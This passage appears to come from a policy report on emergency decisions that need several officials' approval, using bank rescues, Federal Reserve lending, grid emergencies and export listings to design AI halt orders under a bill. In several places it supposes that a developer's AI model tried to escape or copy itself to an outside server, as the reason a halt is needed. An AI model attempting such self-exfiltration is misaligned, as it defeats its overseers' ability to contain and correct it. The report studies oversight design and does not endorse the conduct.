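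All three bodies agreed in public. Paulson (2008), in *Statement by Secretary Paulson on the Sale of Wachovia Bank*, endorsed the view of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve that a failure would have posed a systemic risk. But according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report of 2011, Bair privately told the FDIC board that she was not completely comfortable with using the exception. She had gone along with it because of her colleagues' views and because the law gave several decision-makers a say.

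Her second reason poses a problem for anyone who favours concurrence, because she seems to have taken the other approvers as a reason to worry less about her own vote. She also had little time, since Wachovia might not have lasted another day of trading.

The decision rested mainly on the premise that no buyer would proceed without help. That may well have been true on Sunday night, but within days Wells Fargo came back with an offer that needed no FDIC assistance, and the FDIC accepted it in place of Citigroup's. The three bodies had relied on much the same information about the buyers, so consulting all three was unlikely to reveal that Wells Fargo might change its mind, which became clear with more time.

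### Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, March 10–12, 2023

On Wednesday, March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) announced that it had sold securities at a loss of $1.8 billion to cover withdrawals. Its chief executive urged clients to stay calm, but they withdrew money faster. On Friday, March 10, California's banking regulator closed the bank and made the FDIC its receiver. The three approvals were needed to protect deposits above $250,000, which made up most of the bank's deposits, but not to close the bank.

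Invoking the exception took roughly two days, according to GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025). Over the weekend, staff at the FDIC and the Federal Reserve collected figures on withdrawals from other banks, tracked emergency borrowing, and asked companies whether they could still pay their employees. Treasury staff spoke to investors and asset managers, and met frequently with Secretary Janet Yellen. The FDIC's lawyers sent drafts to staff at the Treasury and at the two other agencies whose heads sat on the FDIC board, and revised them in response.

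The FDIC board was due to meet at 4:30 p.m. on Sunday, but one of the FDIC's lawyers did not sign the memorandum recommending the exception until 4:49, and its general counsel signed at 4:51. As for the other two approvals, Tetrick (2023) wrote in the memorandum, *Systemic Risk Exception Recommendation*, that the Federal Reserve Board expected to make a comparable recommendation and that the Secretary expected to agree after consulting the President.

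The meeting ran from 5:02 to 5:17, according to the FDIC's *Minutes of the March 12, 2023 Special Meeting of the Board* (2023). Staff described the banks and warned of a wave of failures. The transcript in the FDIC's *Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2023) shows that the chairman, Martin Gruenberg, asked for questions and nobody had any. He said all the members had been able to review the cases beforehand. All five voted in favour. Two of them, Travis Hill and Jonathan McKernan, were attending their first meeting, and the recommendation would have failed if both had voted no.

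Gruenberg sent the result to Yellen in a letter the same day (Gruenberg (2023), in *Silicon Valley Bank*). The Federal Reserve Board also voted unanimously, and Yellen made the determination. New York's regulator had closed Signature Bank that day. By 6:41 p.m., Lichtenberg (2023) had reported the joint announcement that depositors at both SVB and Signature would get all their money. The announcement came at most 84 minutes after the FDIC meeting ended and at most 110 minutes after the general counsel signed the memorandum.

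The official papers do not show anyone hesitating, though members could have settled their doubts before the meeting. McKernan later sounded warier than his vote had suggested. In his *Statement by FDIC Board Member Jonathan McKernan on First Republic Bank*, he argued that officials should be sceptical of any use of these emergency powers, and he was pleased that the FDIC had dealt with First Republic, a third troubled bank, without them.

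The board's resolution had also covered First Republic, but only if it went into receivership, and the bank stayed open that weekend. The FDIC needed another two-thirds vote of the board to complete any transaction involving the banks. The first approval let the government promise depositors their money on Sunday night, while the board could take longer to decide who would buy the banks.

GAO concluded that the intervention probably helped prevent further instability, but it could not separate the effect of the guarantee from that of an emergency lending programme announced the same evening. The FDIC expects the guarantee to cost its fund $16.7 billion, which it is recovering from other banks. The Congressional Research Service notes that those banks might have coped with the withdrawals on their own, so the rescue may have been unnecessary despite the three approvals.

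### Did the approvals cost only hours?

The 110 minutes on Sunday evening are the best evidence that three approvals don't have to take weeks. The two boards and the Treasury had prepared in parallel, so the formal votes did not have to wait for three separate investigations.

However, the 110 minutes do not include the work of getting the bodies to agree. The two days that GAO describes include that work, but also evidence-gathering that Yellen would have needed even if she had been deciding alone. The approvals therefore added somewhere between almost no time and two days, and the documents do not allow a closer estimate. It also helped that most bank business stops at the weekend, because officials could use all of Saturday and Sunday and still announce a decision before Monday. A model such as Halden's runs at weekends, so a two-day process could take up all the time available.

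Another major reason for the speed was that all three bodies wanted to act. Tetrick's memorandum treated the other approvals as expected before the FDIC directors had voted, and the directors then agreed without asking any questions. In 2008 Bair's reservations did not delay the decision because she chose not to insist on them. Neither case shows how long the process takes when a required approver actually objects.

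A list of past uses cannot show how often a board would have refused. If officials learn in a phone call that one board will refuse, they will probably drop the idea, and no vote will record the refusal. The six uses are the cases in which agreement was possible. They suggest how long the approvals for an AI halt order would take if everyone was willing and the papers were nearly ready, and a drafter should allow at least that much time.

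Requiring three approvals also gives limited protection when all three approvers want the same thing. During the financial crisis, the three bodies all wanted programmes open to every bank, including healthy ones, and they approved them by reading the exception broadly, although Congress had intended it for dealing with failed banks. GAO doubted the legal basis for some uses, and in 2010 Congress restricted the exception to banks in receivership.

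Since 2023, Congress has asked for more information but has not changed who must approve a determination. A recent law requires a failed bank's regulator to report on how it supervised the bank and widens GAO's review. The House Financial Services Committee's *Increasing Financial Regulatory Accountability and Transparency Act* (2024) would also have required notice to two congressional committees before each determination and delivery of the supporting documents within three days after it.

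### How much a rescue resembles a halt

A bank rescue and an AI halt both require a quick decision based on a forecast. The FDIC directors could not know on Sunday whether more bank runs would follow on Monday, just as the Secretary in the Halden case cannot be sure what the logs mean. But the banking agencies had better evidence, because they had examiners in close contact with the banks, years of regular financial reports, and experience of earlier panics. An AI agency might have a few hours of disputed logs and no past case to compare them with.

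SVB's depositors wanted the guarantee, and the banks that would pay for it had little chance to object over a weekend. Halden, by contrast, would have strong reason to resist a halt, and its lawyers could look for the approver most likely to say no. The 2010 receivership power is closer to a halt in that it can be imposed on an unwilling company, but it has never been used.

Closing the banks was the step most like a halt order in March 2023, and in each case a single state regulator took it. The three federal bodies decided only how much of depositors' money to protect afterwards.

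The officials in 2023 risked more blame by refusing than by agreeing. If the FDIC board had voted no and other banks had failed on Monday, people would have blamed the board. Officials deciding whether to halt AI are more likely to be blamed for agreeing, because the disruption a halt causes is easier to see than the harm it prevents.

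## What does Treasury approval add to the Federal Reserve's emergency lending power?

Congress wrote the three approvals into the bank rules from the start, so nobody can compare how officials used those powers with and without the approvals. The Federal Reserve's emergency lending power allows a rough comparison. The Federal Reserve Board could use it on its own for 78 years, but since July 2010 it has also needed the Treasury Secretary's approval.

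### What section 13(3) permits

The Federal Reserve ordinarily lends to banks. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act (12 U.S.C. 343) lets it lend more widely in "unusual and exigent circumstances". Congress added the section in 1932, after thousands of banks had failed and many surviving banks had become reluctant to lend, as Wheelock explains in *Emergency Lending to Nonbank Borrowers*.

At least five of the seven governors must vote to use the power, though a special rule applies when members are missing. Under the current text, which the Federal Reserve publishes, borrowers must provide security and be unable to get adequate credit from banks. The Board must report to two congressional committees within seven days of authorising any assistance, and every 30 days after that.

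The Federal Reserve made little use of this power before 2008. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* counts 123 loans to nonfinancial firms between 1932 and 1936, worth $1.5 million in total, and no credit to any nonbank from then until 2008.

### When the Board decided alone

In March 2008 the Board used section 13(3) to help JPMorgan Chase take over Bear Stearns, an investment bank close to failure. It made a short bridge loan and then lent $29 billion to finance the purchase of Bear Stearns's troubled assets. In September it gave AIG, a large insurer, an $85 billion line of credit. Treasury supported both rescues, but the law would have allowed the Board to go ahead over the Secretary's objection.

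The Board also decided on its own which firms not to help. It let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt in September 2008, and Ben Bernanke, then its chairman, later testified that Lehman's collateral had been inadequate. The Congressional Research Service points out that some of the Board's rescues raised concerns about collateral too.

Borrowers repaid all the credit the Federal Reserve extended under section 13(3) during the crisis, and the Federal Reserve earned more than $30 billion. But nobody could have counted on that in 2008, and many members of Congress disliked seeing unelected officials choose which companies to save. Congress concluded that the Federal Reserve Board had overstepped, according to *Revising the Legal Framework for Non-Bank Emergency Lending* (2021), a staff report from the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research group whose members come from finance, business,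 law and academia.

### The 2010 amendment

The U.S. Department of the Treasury proposed the new check itself in July 2009. Its draft, *Title XIII—Additional Improvements for Financial Crisis Management*, consists of a single amendment that would have required the Secretary's "prior written approval" in addition to the five votes. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Board may not "establish any program or facility" under section 13(3) without the Secretary's prior approval. This approval need not be in writing, and it applies to a programme as a whole, so the Federal Reserve can make thousands of loans under it without going back to the Secretary.

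The Secretary's power over renewals, which caused the dispute of November 2020, comes from a Federal Reserve regulation of December 2015. The act does not mention renewals, but it required the Board to write the regulation in consultation with the Secretary. Under the regulation, a programme's lending stops within a year unless five governors and the Secretary agree to extend it.

Congress made other changes to section 13(3) in 2010, which complicates the comparison. A programme must now be open to a broad class of borrowers, and the Board may not design one to rescue a single company. The Bear Stearns and AIG loans would be illegal today even with the Secretary's approval. Bernanke accepted this restriction because failing financial firms could now go into receivership through a three-key determination. The approval rule in section 13(3) therefore applies only to broader programmes.

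### The programmes of 2020 and 2023

The Board first needed the Secretary's approval in March 2020, when the pandemic froze several credit markets. On March 17 it announced one programme to buy short-term corporate debt and another to lend to large securities dealers. It added a programme to support money market funds on March 18 and three more on March 23, for corporate bonds and for securities backed by consumer and business loans. Secretary Steven Mnuchin approved all six. Neither the Congressional Research Service nor the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation records when the Board asked him, so how long he took to approve them is unknown.

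In March 2023, the Federal Reserve authorised an emergency lending programme, obtained Treasury approval and announced the programme in one day. The Federal Reserve (2025) told Congress that the Board authorised the Bank Term Funding Program on Sunday, March 12, when officials also promised to protect depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank. The programme offered banks loans of up to a year and valued their securities at face value, although market prices had fallen. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Term Funding Program (BTFP) and Other Federal Reserve Support* reports that the vote was unanimous and that Treasury Secretary Yellen approved. *The Federal Reserve's Response to the 2023 Banking Turmoil* (Arseneau, Klee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Federal Reserve announced the programme that Sunday and opened it on Monday morning, but does not give a separate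 time for the request for Treasury approval.

The Board had acted about as fast before it needed the Secretary's approval. It announced a programme for securities dealers on Sunday, March 16, 2008, during the Bear Stearns crisis. The requirement seems to add little delay when the Secretary is willing, though earlier work helped in the later cases. Most of the March 2020 programmes were modelled on those of 2008, and the 2023 programme used the Federal Reserve's existing systems for lending to banks. Officials halting an AI model for the first time would have no earlier order to copy.

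#### Refusals and conditions

The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation describes no case in 2020 in which Mnuchin refused to let the Board start a programme. As with the bank determinations, this is weak evidence that he never refused, because a private refusal might leave no public record.

The conditions a Secretary attaches to approval are even harder to trace. The committee argues that the power to approve gives the Secretary control over a programme's design, terms and duration, because the Board is unlikely to abandon a proposal in a crisis over terms it dislikes. Treasury's money adds to that control. Section 13(3) requires enough security to protect taxpayers, and many borrowers in 2020 had none to offer, so Treasury agreed to absorb the first losses on most of the programmes. The Board would have needed Treasury's help with those programmes even if the law had not required Treasury's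 approval.

The Main Street Lending Program, which bought bank loans to small and mid-sized businesses, shows how strict terms can limit a programme that everyone has formally approved. Mnuchin said in April 2020 that his "base case scenario" was to recover the government's money, and the programme's terms reflected that aim. Borrowers needed a good credit record and, until late October, had to borrow at least $250,000. The programme bought $16.5 billion of loans, against a limit of $600 billion, while credit conditions for such businesses worsened. The committee could not tell which terms came from Treasury and which from the Federal Reserve.

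An official who must approve AI halts could weaken an order in the same way. Suppose the Director of National Intelligence will agree to the Halden order only if engineers may keep using the model internally. The Commerce Secretary accepts because a partial halt seems better than none. The public record shows that both officials agreed, but the model stays connected to the systems from which it may have tried to escape.

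### The dispute of November 2020

On November 19, 2020, sixteen days after President Trump lost the election, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin wrote to the Federal Reserve's chairman, Jerome Powell, about nine pandemic programmes. He asked for a 90-day extension of four, while the other five were to stop lending on December 31, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Letter from Secretary Steven T. Mnuchin on the Status of Facilities* (2020). Those five used money from the CARES Act, the main pandemic relief law of March 2020, to support corporate bonds, state and city borrowing, securities backed by loans, and lending to smaller businesses. Mnuchin also asked the Federal Reserve to return the unused money so that Congress could spend $455 billion on other things.

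On July 28, 2020, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin approved a three-month extension of several programmes, including both of the corporate bond programmes he later ended (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Statement from Secretary Steven T. Mnuchin on the Extension of Facilities*, 2020).

The Federal Reserve objected publicly within hours, saying it would prefer to keep the "full suite" of programmes as a backstop for a "still-strained and vulnerable economy", according to Banking Dive. The objection had no legal effect because the Board could not extend a programme without the Secretary's approval. The next day Powell agreed to return the money. In his reply, *Letter from Chair Powell to Secretary Mnuchin regarding emergency lending facilities* (2020), he did not repeat the objection and noted that the CARES Act gave the Secretary sole authority over these investments.

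On November 30 Mnuchin approved the four extensions he had asked for, after a unanimous Board vote (Lang (2020), in *Fed, Treasury agree to extend four lending facilities to March 31*). His approval came eleven days after his letter, but the programmes had not yet expired, so the delay is weak evidence of how fast the two sides could have acted in an emergency.

#### Whether Mnuchin had a choice

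Mnuchin told senators on December 1 that ending the five programmes "was not an economic decision". He argued that the CARES Act ended his authority on December 31 (transcript in Senate Banking Committee, *The Quarterly CARES Act Report to Congress*, 2021). He thought it implausible that Congress had meant to let him invest $500 billion in loans for ever. All Republicans on the committee had signed a letter supporting his reading of the Act.

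An analysis published by Brookings, a Washington think tank, accepted that Treasury could make no new commitments after that date. But it argued that the law did not force Mnuchin to withdraw money he had already committed, and that he alone was responsible for withdrawing it. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation also thought the deadline most likely did not apply to money already invested. Mnuchin's critics seem to have the better argument on whether he had to take the money back.

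Senator Sherrod Brown, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Mnuchin of trying to sabotage the economy before President-elect Biden took office. The timing made the accusation plausible but does not prove a motive, and Mnuchin did extend the programmes that used no CARES Act money. An approver can end a programme by refusing to extend it, whether he wants it to fail or honestly believes that the law forbids an extension.

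A later Secretary might have restarted the programmes with other funds. Congress largely prevented this in late December with a law that barred the five programmes from new lending after the end of the year, apart from a few days' grace for Main Street loans, and restricted Treasury's ability to finance copies of most of them.

There is no evidence that the closures did serious harm. Senator Pat Toomey, a Republican, told the hearing that financial markets had not reacted to the announcement, and the five programmes had lent only about 2 percent of what their limits allowed. However, a backstop can help without lending much. The corporate bond programmes had calmed investors mainly by existing, and markets did not seize up again that winter, so there was no test of how much harm their absence would do.

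### What renewals would mean for a halt order

The 2010 amendment, usually described as a check on starting emergency loans, also let one official end programmes in November 2020 that the Board wanted to continue, by withholding his signature. A law that required several officials to agree to each renewal of an AI halt would likewise let any one of them end it.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary renew a halt order alone. If Congress kept the bill's time limits but required the Director of National Intelligence to concur at every stage, keeping Halden's model offline for a year would take five concurrences, for a 45-day provisional order, a 90-day final order and three renewals. If the Director had a one-in-ten chance of refusing each time, and the decisions were independent, the halt would have a 59 percent chance of lasting the year. Real decisions would not be independent,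 since a Director who agreed in March would probably agree in June if nothing had changed. But a new Director might refuse, and Halden would know the date of each decision and need to persuade only one official.

Refusing to renew an order is also easier than cancelling one. To lift Halden's halt early, an official would have to sign something saying the model could run again. If the order has an expiry date, the Director can wait, or say the evidence is unclear, and the model can run again without anyone having found it safe. Restarting the halt could then be difficult, because the FRONTIER Act allows a second provisional order against the same activity only on materially different facts.

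Expiry dates help prevent a company from staying closed because officials have stopped paying attention. The Secretary who ordered the halt may be slow to admit a mistake, and a second official who reviews the file every 90 days could notice that Halden has fixed the problem. If Congress wants that protection, it could require a new finding for each renewal without giving the second official a veto each time. It could also require the Director to explain any refusal in writing, and extend the order briefly while the two officials try to settle the disagreement. In any case, the law should say whether renewals need concurrence. Section 13(3) left that to a regulation, which few people noticed until the two sides disagreed.

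Section 13(3) requires Treasury approval to establish a programme but does not mention changing its terms. The Board made such a change in January 2024, when it raised the minimum interest rate on new loans from the Bank Term Funding Program, partly because some banks appeared to be borrowing for profit. If a halt law had the same gap, officials would argue about whether the Secretary could extend Halden's order from training to internal use without asking the Director again.

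### Does approval make the central bank political?

Governments give central banks some independence so that politicians cannot, for example, cut interest rates to win an election. Critics of the approval rule worry that it brings the Federal Reserve under political influence in a crisis, when its decisions matter most. The Board needs approval from the Treasury Secretary, a member of the President's cabinet, and may soften its proposals or public comments to get it. The dispute of 2020 supports part of this worry, since a departing administration overruled the Board on an economic question.

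The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation is more concerned that when Treasury and the Federal Reserve design a programme together, outsiders cannot tell who is responsible for its failures. If the public blames the Federal Reserve for Treasury's choices, politicians may find it easier to attack its independence in other areas, including interest rates.

Supporters of the rule reply that risky lending is a way of spending public money, because a loan that may never be repaid is close to a grant. They argue that voters should be able to hold someone responsible for that spending, and that voters can remove the President who appointed the Treasury Secretary but not a Federal Reserve governor. Toomey made a related point at the hearing when he said that Congress, not the Federal Reserve, should decide whether to help industries full of insolvent companies.

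The committee agrees about risky loans but draws a different conclusion. It would have Treasury decide whether a proposed programme for nonbanks carries significant credit risk. If so, Treasury alone would set the terms and put its name on the programme, and the Federal Reserve would only advise and administer it. If not, the Federal Reserve would decide alone. This would make responsibility clearer than joint approval does, but Treasury could classify a programme as risky in order to take it over.

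The argument about public money applies only loosely to AI, because a halt order costs the government little, though it costs the developer and its customers a great deal. But the case for an accountable official is at least as strong when the government shuts down a company's product as when it lends money. Both House bills already provide for one, because a cabinet secretary would make the decision. In section 13(3), Congress required a political official to approve a decision made by specialists with long terms. Requiring a specialist body to approve a cabinet secretary's decision would do the reverse, protecting against political motives more than against unaccountable experts.

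Under either arrangement, it would be hard to tell who was to blame. In the reports that section 13(3) requires, the Board must explain why it acted and on what terms, but it need not disclose which terms the Secretary insisted on or what the Secretary refused. A bill that the House Financial Services Committee approved in 2024 would have let two congressional committees request further information about any programme. A halt law could go further and require each approver to record any conditions and objections, so that if Halden's model escaped, Congress could find out who had insisted on leaving it running.

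## How do joint findings by several agencies work in practice?

The three-key determination and the Federal Reserve's lending power both give every named approver a veto. For other emergency decisions, lawmakers have instead put agencies on one council that decides by vote, let one official activate a power that another then uses, allowed any of several officials to warn of an emergency, or made a restriction easier to impose than to lift. Each arrangement changes who could block an AI halt and how long agreement might take.

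### A vote in a council

The Financial Stability Oversight Council consists of the heads of the main US financial regulators and is chaired by the Treasury Secretary. It can place a large financial company that is not a bank under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's troubles could threaten financial stability. The U.S. Code's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* requires the votes of at least two-thirds of the serving members, including the chair. The Council has ten voting members, so when every seat is filled, seven must agree and any four can block a designation. The Treasury Secretary can also block one alone. Members must cast their own votes because the law forbids them to delegate the decision.

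Under the ordinary procedure, a company has 30 days to ask for a hearing after the Council sends written notice of a proposed designation. The Council must schedule the hearing within another 30 days and announce its decision within 60 days of the hearing. A contested designation can therefore take 120 days from notice, and an uncontested one about 40.

In an emergency, the Council can waive or shorten these steps and tell the company within 24 hours of doing so. The waiver needs a two-thirds vote that includes the chair, so the emergency exception removes the waiting time without changing the number of votes required. The company can contest the waiver afterwards. It has 10 days to request a hearing, the Council has 15 days to schedule it, and a final decision must follow within 30 days, for a maximum of 55 days.

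The Council has designated four companies, AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife, according to the Congressional Research Service. MetLife, an insurer, fought designation hardest. The Council told MetLife in July 2013 that the company had entered the last stage of review, sent the formal notice in September 2014, held a hearing in November and voted 9–1 for designation on December 18. The vote came 105 days after the notice and about 17 months after the last stage began. Nobody thought MetLife was about to fail, so the case is weak evidence of how fast the Council could act in a panic.

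Agreement among several officials does not guarantee a sound decision. Nine senior officials on the Financial Stability Oversight Council voted to designate MetLife as systemically important. The only vote against came from the member whom the law requires to have insurance expertise. In March 2016 a federal judge struck the designation down under a fairly lenient standard of review, partly because the Council had not assessed how likely MetLife was to get into distress and had not considered the cost to the company. Most of the nine supervised banks or markets, and they may have relied on the same staff analysis. An AI council could have the same problem if only one member understood model weights.

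The Council must review each designation every year, but ending one also takes a two-thirds vote that includes the chair. Six of the ten members could believe that a company no longer poses a threat and be unable to release it. The Council still released AIG and GE Capital after they changed their businesses, and it released Prudential, the last of the four designated companies, in October 2018.

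### A chain of two officials

Electricity law divides an emergency decision between the President and the Energy Secretary. The President first gives the Secretary a written determination that a grid security emergency exists. The U.S. Code's *Critical electric infrastructure security* defines this as an actual or imminent cyberattack, electromagnetic pulse, solar storm or physical attack that seriously harms the reliability of critical parts of the grid. The Secretary may then order power companies, without notice or a hearing, to take whatever measures the Secretary judges necessary. Under this process, companies do not have to do anything until both officials have acted.

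The President and the Secretary must both act, but the President decides whether there is an emergency and the Secretary decides what to do about it. If a chain like this applied to AI, the President might correctly find that some models were an urgent danger, and the Secretary might then wrongly include Halden's in the halt without a second official having checked Halden's logs. In the three-key determination, by contrast, the approvers' questions overlap.

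The U.S. Congress limited each order to 15 days and required a new written determination from the President for every extension. Keeping an order in force for 60 days would take four determinations, and a year would take 25. These renewals would take up the time of an already busy President.

The Energy Department has avoided adding any further approvals below the President. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Internal Procedures for Issuance of a Grid Security Emergency Order* (2018), an internal council meets at least once and sends the Secretary recommendations. Officials also try to consult the power industry, other regulators, Canada and Mexico if there is time. The Secretary can replace any of these steps with another procedure. One commenter on the draft rule wanted an industry council to vet each order before the Secretary issued it. The department refused, explaining in the Federal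 Register (2018) that it needed flexibility.

No president appears to have declared a grid security emergency since Congress created the power in December 2015, so there is no record of how long the two steps take. (President Trump did declare an emergency concerning the grid in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *Grid Security Redux*, that order restricts foreign-made equipment and relies on other laws.)

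Stockton (2018), in *Resilience for Grid Security Emergencies*, examined what might slow this process. The law's criteria for declaring an emergency are broad and could be ambiguous, especially when an attack has not yet begun. He thought the President should keep the freedom this allows but that officials might want more detailed criteria for their own discussions. He also argued that the government and power companies should draft template orders in advance, because the start of an attack is the worst time to write one. The report on a later exercise, as summarised by HSToday, similarly recommended that the industry and the Energy Department agree on how officials would design and issue the orders.

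Stockton distinguished low-risk precautions from drastic measures. If an attack seems likely, utilities can call in extra staff and increase available generation, and they will have lost little if nothing happens. Cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid is a much harder choice. A halt law could make a similar distinction. One official might be allowed to order Halden to preserve its logs and block outgoing transfers of model weights, since a mistaken order would do Halden little harm, while stopping all training would need a second approval.

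The Energy Secretary also has an older emergency power, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, that doesn't require a presidential determination. *The President and the Power Grid*, an essay in the Michigan Law Review, describes how the Energy Department has used it since May 2025 to stop utilities from closing old coal plants. The first order reached a Michigan utility about a week before its plant was due to close, although state and federal regulators had found the plant was not needed. Until then, the department had issued such orders only at the request of a utility, a state or a grid operator. Within months the utility had lost more than $100 million.

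A chain therefore protects companies only if officials lack an easier route to the same result. It might not have helped the Michigan utility anyway, because the President had directed the policy and would presumably have signed a determination. But if Congress required two approvals for an AI halt and left export controls available, officials who could not get the second approval might use them, as Commerce did in June.

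### Several officials who can raise the alarm

Under 21 U.S.C. 360bbb-3, the US Health Secretary can authorise emergency use of an unapproved drug, vaccine or test only after an official finds that there is an emergency or a significant potential for one. The Defense Secretary can make that finding for a threat to US forces, the Homeland Security Secretary for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, and the Health Secretary for a threat to public health. Any one of these findings allows the Health Secretary to declare that the circumstances justify emergency authorisations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of the Health Department, then reviews each product.

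This is weaker than a 1-of-3 rule, because the Defense Secretary can open the process but cannot authorise a product, and the Health Secretary may decline to go further. But if the Health Secretary makes the finding, no other department has to agree at any stage.

On February 4, 2020, Health Secretary Alex Azar found that the new coronavirus was a public health emergency with implications for national security, and declared that this justified authorising tests. The FDA, which is part of Azar's department, authorised the first test the same day. State laboratories soon found that many of the test kits gave unreliable results. Requiring a second department to agree might not have prevented this, since contamination during manufacture was part of the problem. But the same-day authorisation shows how fast a single department can move when it controls every step.

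The process took longer when it began at the Defense Department. In June 2018 the department found that there was a military emergency because troops in combat needed freeze-dried plasma, which medics can use to treat severe bleeding. The Health Secretary's declaration and the FDA's authorisation followed about a month later, in July. The two cases differ in too many ways to show that involving a second department caused the delay.

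For AI, letting other officials start the process would address a weakness of the FRONTIER Act, under which only the Commerce Secretary can find that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Suppose intelligence officials know that a foreign government controls the server to which Halden's model tried to copy itself. The Defense Secretary could make a formal finding, and Commerce would then decide whether to issue an order. This makes it harder for one department to overlook a danger, but the Commerce Secretary could still ignore the finding unless the law set a deadline for responding, which the health statute does not.

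### Easier to impose than to lift

The End-User Review Committee decides which foreign companies and people go on the Entity List, a US export blacklist. Sending them certain American goods or technology requires a licence. Commerce chairs the committee, and State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury also vote. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, as it stood in August 2026, lets the committee add a name by majority vote but requires a unanimous vote to remove one or change its entry. The committee applied the majority rule in January 2025 when it listed Telecom International Myanmar, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025).

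Any member agency can propose an addition. The committee must vote within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal, unless all members agree to wait. When four agencies vote, three can list a company over the fourth's objection, and any one can oppose a removal.

The thresholds are uneven because the committee would rather restrict a harmless company for too long than let a dangerous one buy sensitive technology. It reverses them for validated end-users, foreign buyers whom it trusts enough to receive some items without individual licences. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a unanimous vote to grant that status and a majority to remove it, so in both cases a restriction needs fewer votes than a relaxation.

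An agency that disagrees with a decision under the unanimity rule can appeal to a higher committee, then to a review board and finally to the President. Decisions at those higher levels need not be unanimous. If only the Defense Department wants to keep a company on the list, Commerce can appeal and may win. A dispute also moves up automatically if a committee cannot reach a majority by its deadline. An objection therefore delays a removal and forces more senior officials to take responsibility, but it cannot block the removal for ever.

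A halt law could copy this feature. If the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence still disagreed about Halden after 24 hours, the President could decide. A disagreement would then delay the decision by a day plus however long the President took. Congress would first have to amend the FRONTIER Act's bar on the President.

The listed company has fewer options. It can request removal, and the committee sometimes agrees. In one rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security removed a person from the list at that person's request. But if the committee refuses, the company cannot use Commerce's ordinary appeal process, and only a member agency can take the dispute higher. If the same rule applied to an AI halt, Halden might fix the fault and satisfy three agencies but remain closed because the fourth was unconvinced. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the order would expire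 unless the Secretary made a new finding.

The committee can also decide to inform a single party by private letter without changing the public list. Commerce may have used such a letter against Anthropic in June, but other export rules let it send one without a committee vote, so it may have acted without any other department's agreement.

### Banco Popular, June 6–7, 2017

The European Union can require three institutions to act before it takes over a failing bank. The European Central Bank, which supervises large banks in the euro area, normally finds that the bank is failing or likely to fail. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency created for such cases, then decides what should happen to the bank and writes a plan. The European Commission has 24 hours to endorse or object to the plan. On some points, the Commission can also ask the Council, which represents national governments,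 to object.

Banco Popular, then Spain's sixth-largest bank, was losing deposits quickly in the spring of 2017. On June 6, the ECB found that the bank would soon be unable to pay its debts. Overnight, another Spanish bank, Santander, offered to buy it for one euro. The Resolution Board sent its plan to the Commission shortly after 5 a.m. on June 7, and the Commission endorsed it at about 6:30. Popular opened for business that morning under its new owner. Its shareholders and the holders of its riskiest bonds lost their money.

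The Commission's approval took less than an hour and a half, and all three institutions acted within a day, in the middle of a working week. US officials had a weekend to deal with Wachovia and another for Silicon Valley Bank. As in the American cases, officials had done much of the work beforehand. The Resolution Board had hired a firm to value Popular in May and had begun arranging a sale on June 3. A Commission representative attends the Board's meetings as an observer, so the Commission already knew about the case before dawn that day.

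Popular also did not resist, and its own directors told the ECB on June 6 that they considered the bank likely to fail. Halden's directors would tell the government the opposite, and officials would need time to answer them.

The shareholders' lawsuits showed another problem with shared decisions, which is that people may not know which institution to sue. Many shareholders sued the Resolution Board, which had written the plan. The EU's General Court accepted that the Board was a proper defendant and rejected test cases against it in June 2022. In 2024, seven years after the sale, the higher Court of Justice ruled that they should have sued the Commission, because the Board's plan had acquired legal force only when the Commission endorsed it. A halt law that required two officials to agree could avoid this problem by naming the one who must defend the order in court.

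### What researchers say about shared decisions

Legal scholars have mostly studied how agencies share ordinary regulation. The best-known work is Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi's *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Harvard Law Review, 2012). They observed that Congress often gives several agencies power over the same problem, and they treated laws that require one agency to get another's concurrence as a distinct type. Critics of such overlap usually want to merge the agencies or give the job to one of them. Freeman and Rossi thought this was often impractical and could lose useful expertise, so they preferred to improve coordination through consultation, formal agreements, joint rules and management by the White House.

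In 2010, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) jointly issued standards for cars. The EPA had authority over greenhouse gases and NHTSA over fuel economy, and separate rules could have placed conflicting demands on manufacturers. The agencies combined their technical knowledge and finished in under a year. However, they had unusually strong reasons to cooperate, because the White House had pushed for the agreement and the car industry wanted a single national standard.

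Later work focuses more on conflict. In *Agencies as Adversaries* (2017), Daniel Farber and Anne Joseph O'Connell argue that disputes between agencies can be useful, and that Congress sometimes creates them on purpose. An agency that expects opposition has to collect better evidence, and courts and Congress may learn things from the dispute that they otherwise would not. Sharon Jacobs makes a related argument about energy in *The Statutory Separation of Powers* (2019). Congress let the Energy Secretary propose some electricity rules but left the final decision to an independent commission. When the Secretary proposed extra payments for coal and nuclear plants in 2017, the commission unanimously refused, even though the President had appointed most of its members.

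That refusal is better evidence of a working check than the unanimous bank votes of 2023, because an agency rejected a cabinet secretary's proposal and ended it. The refusal also helps explain why the coal orders that began in 2025 rely on section 202(c), which the Secretary can use without the commission's approval.

When agencies must decide together, one can also trade its agreement for something unrelated to the evidence, and outsiders rarely find out. Joint decisions can end in stalemate too. The Dodd-Frank Act required six financial agencies to write a joint rule on bankers' bonuses by April 2011. They proposed one in 2011 and another in 2016 but finished neither. When some of the agencies tried again in 2024, the Federal Reserve and the SEC did not join them.

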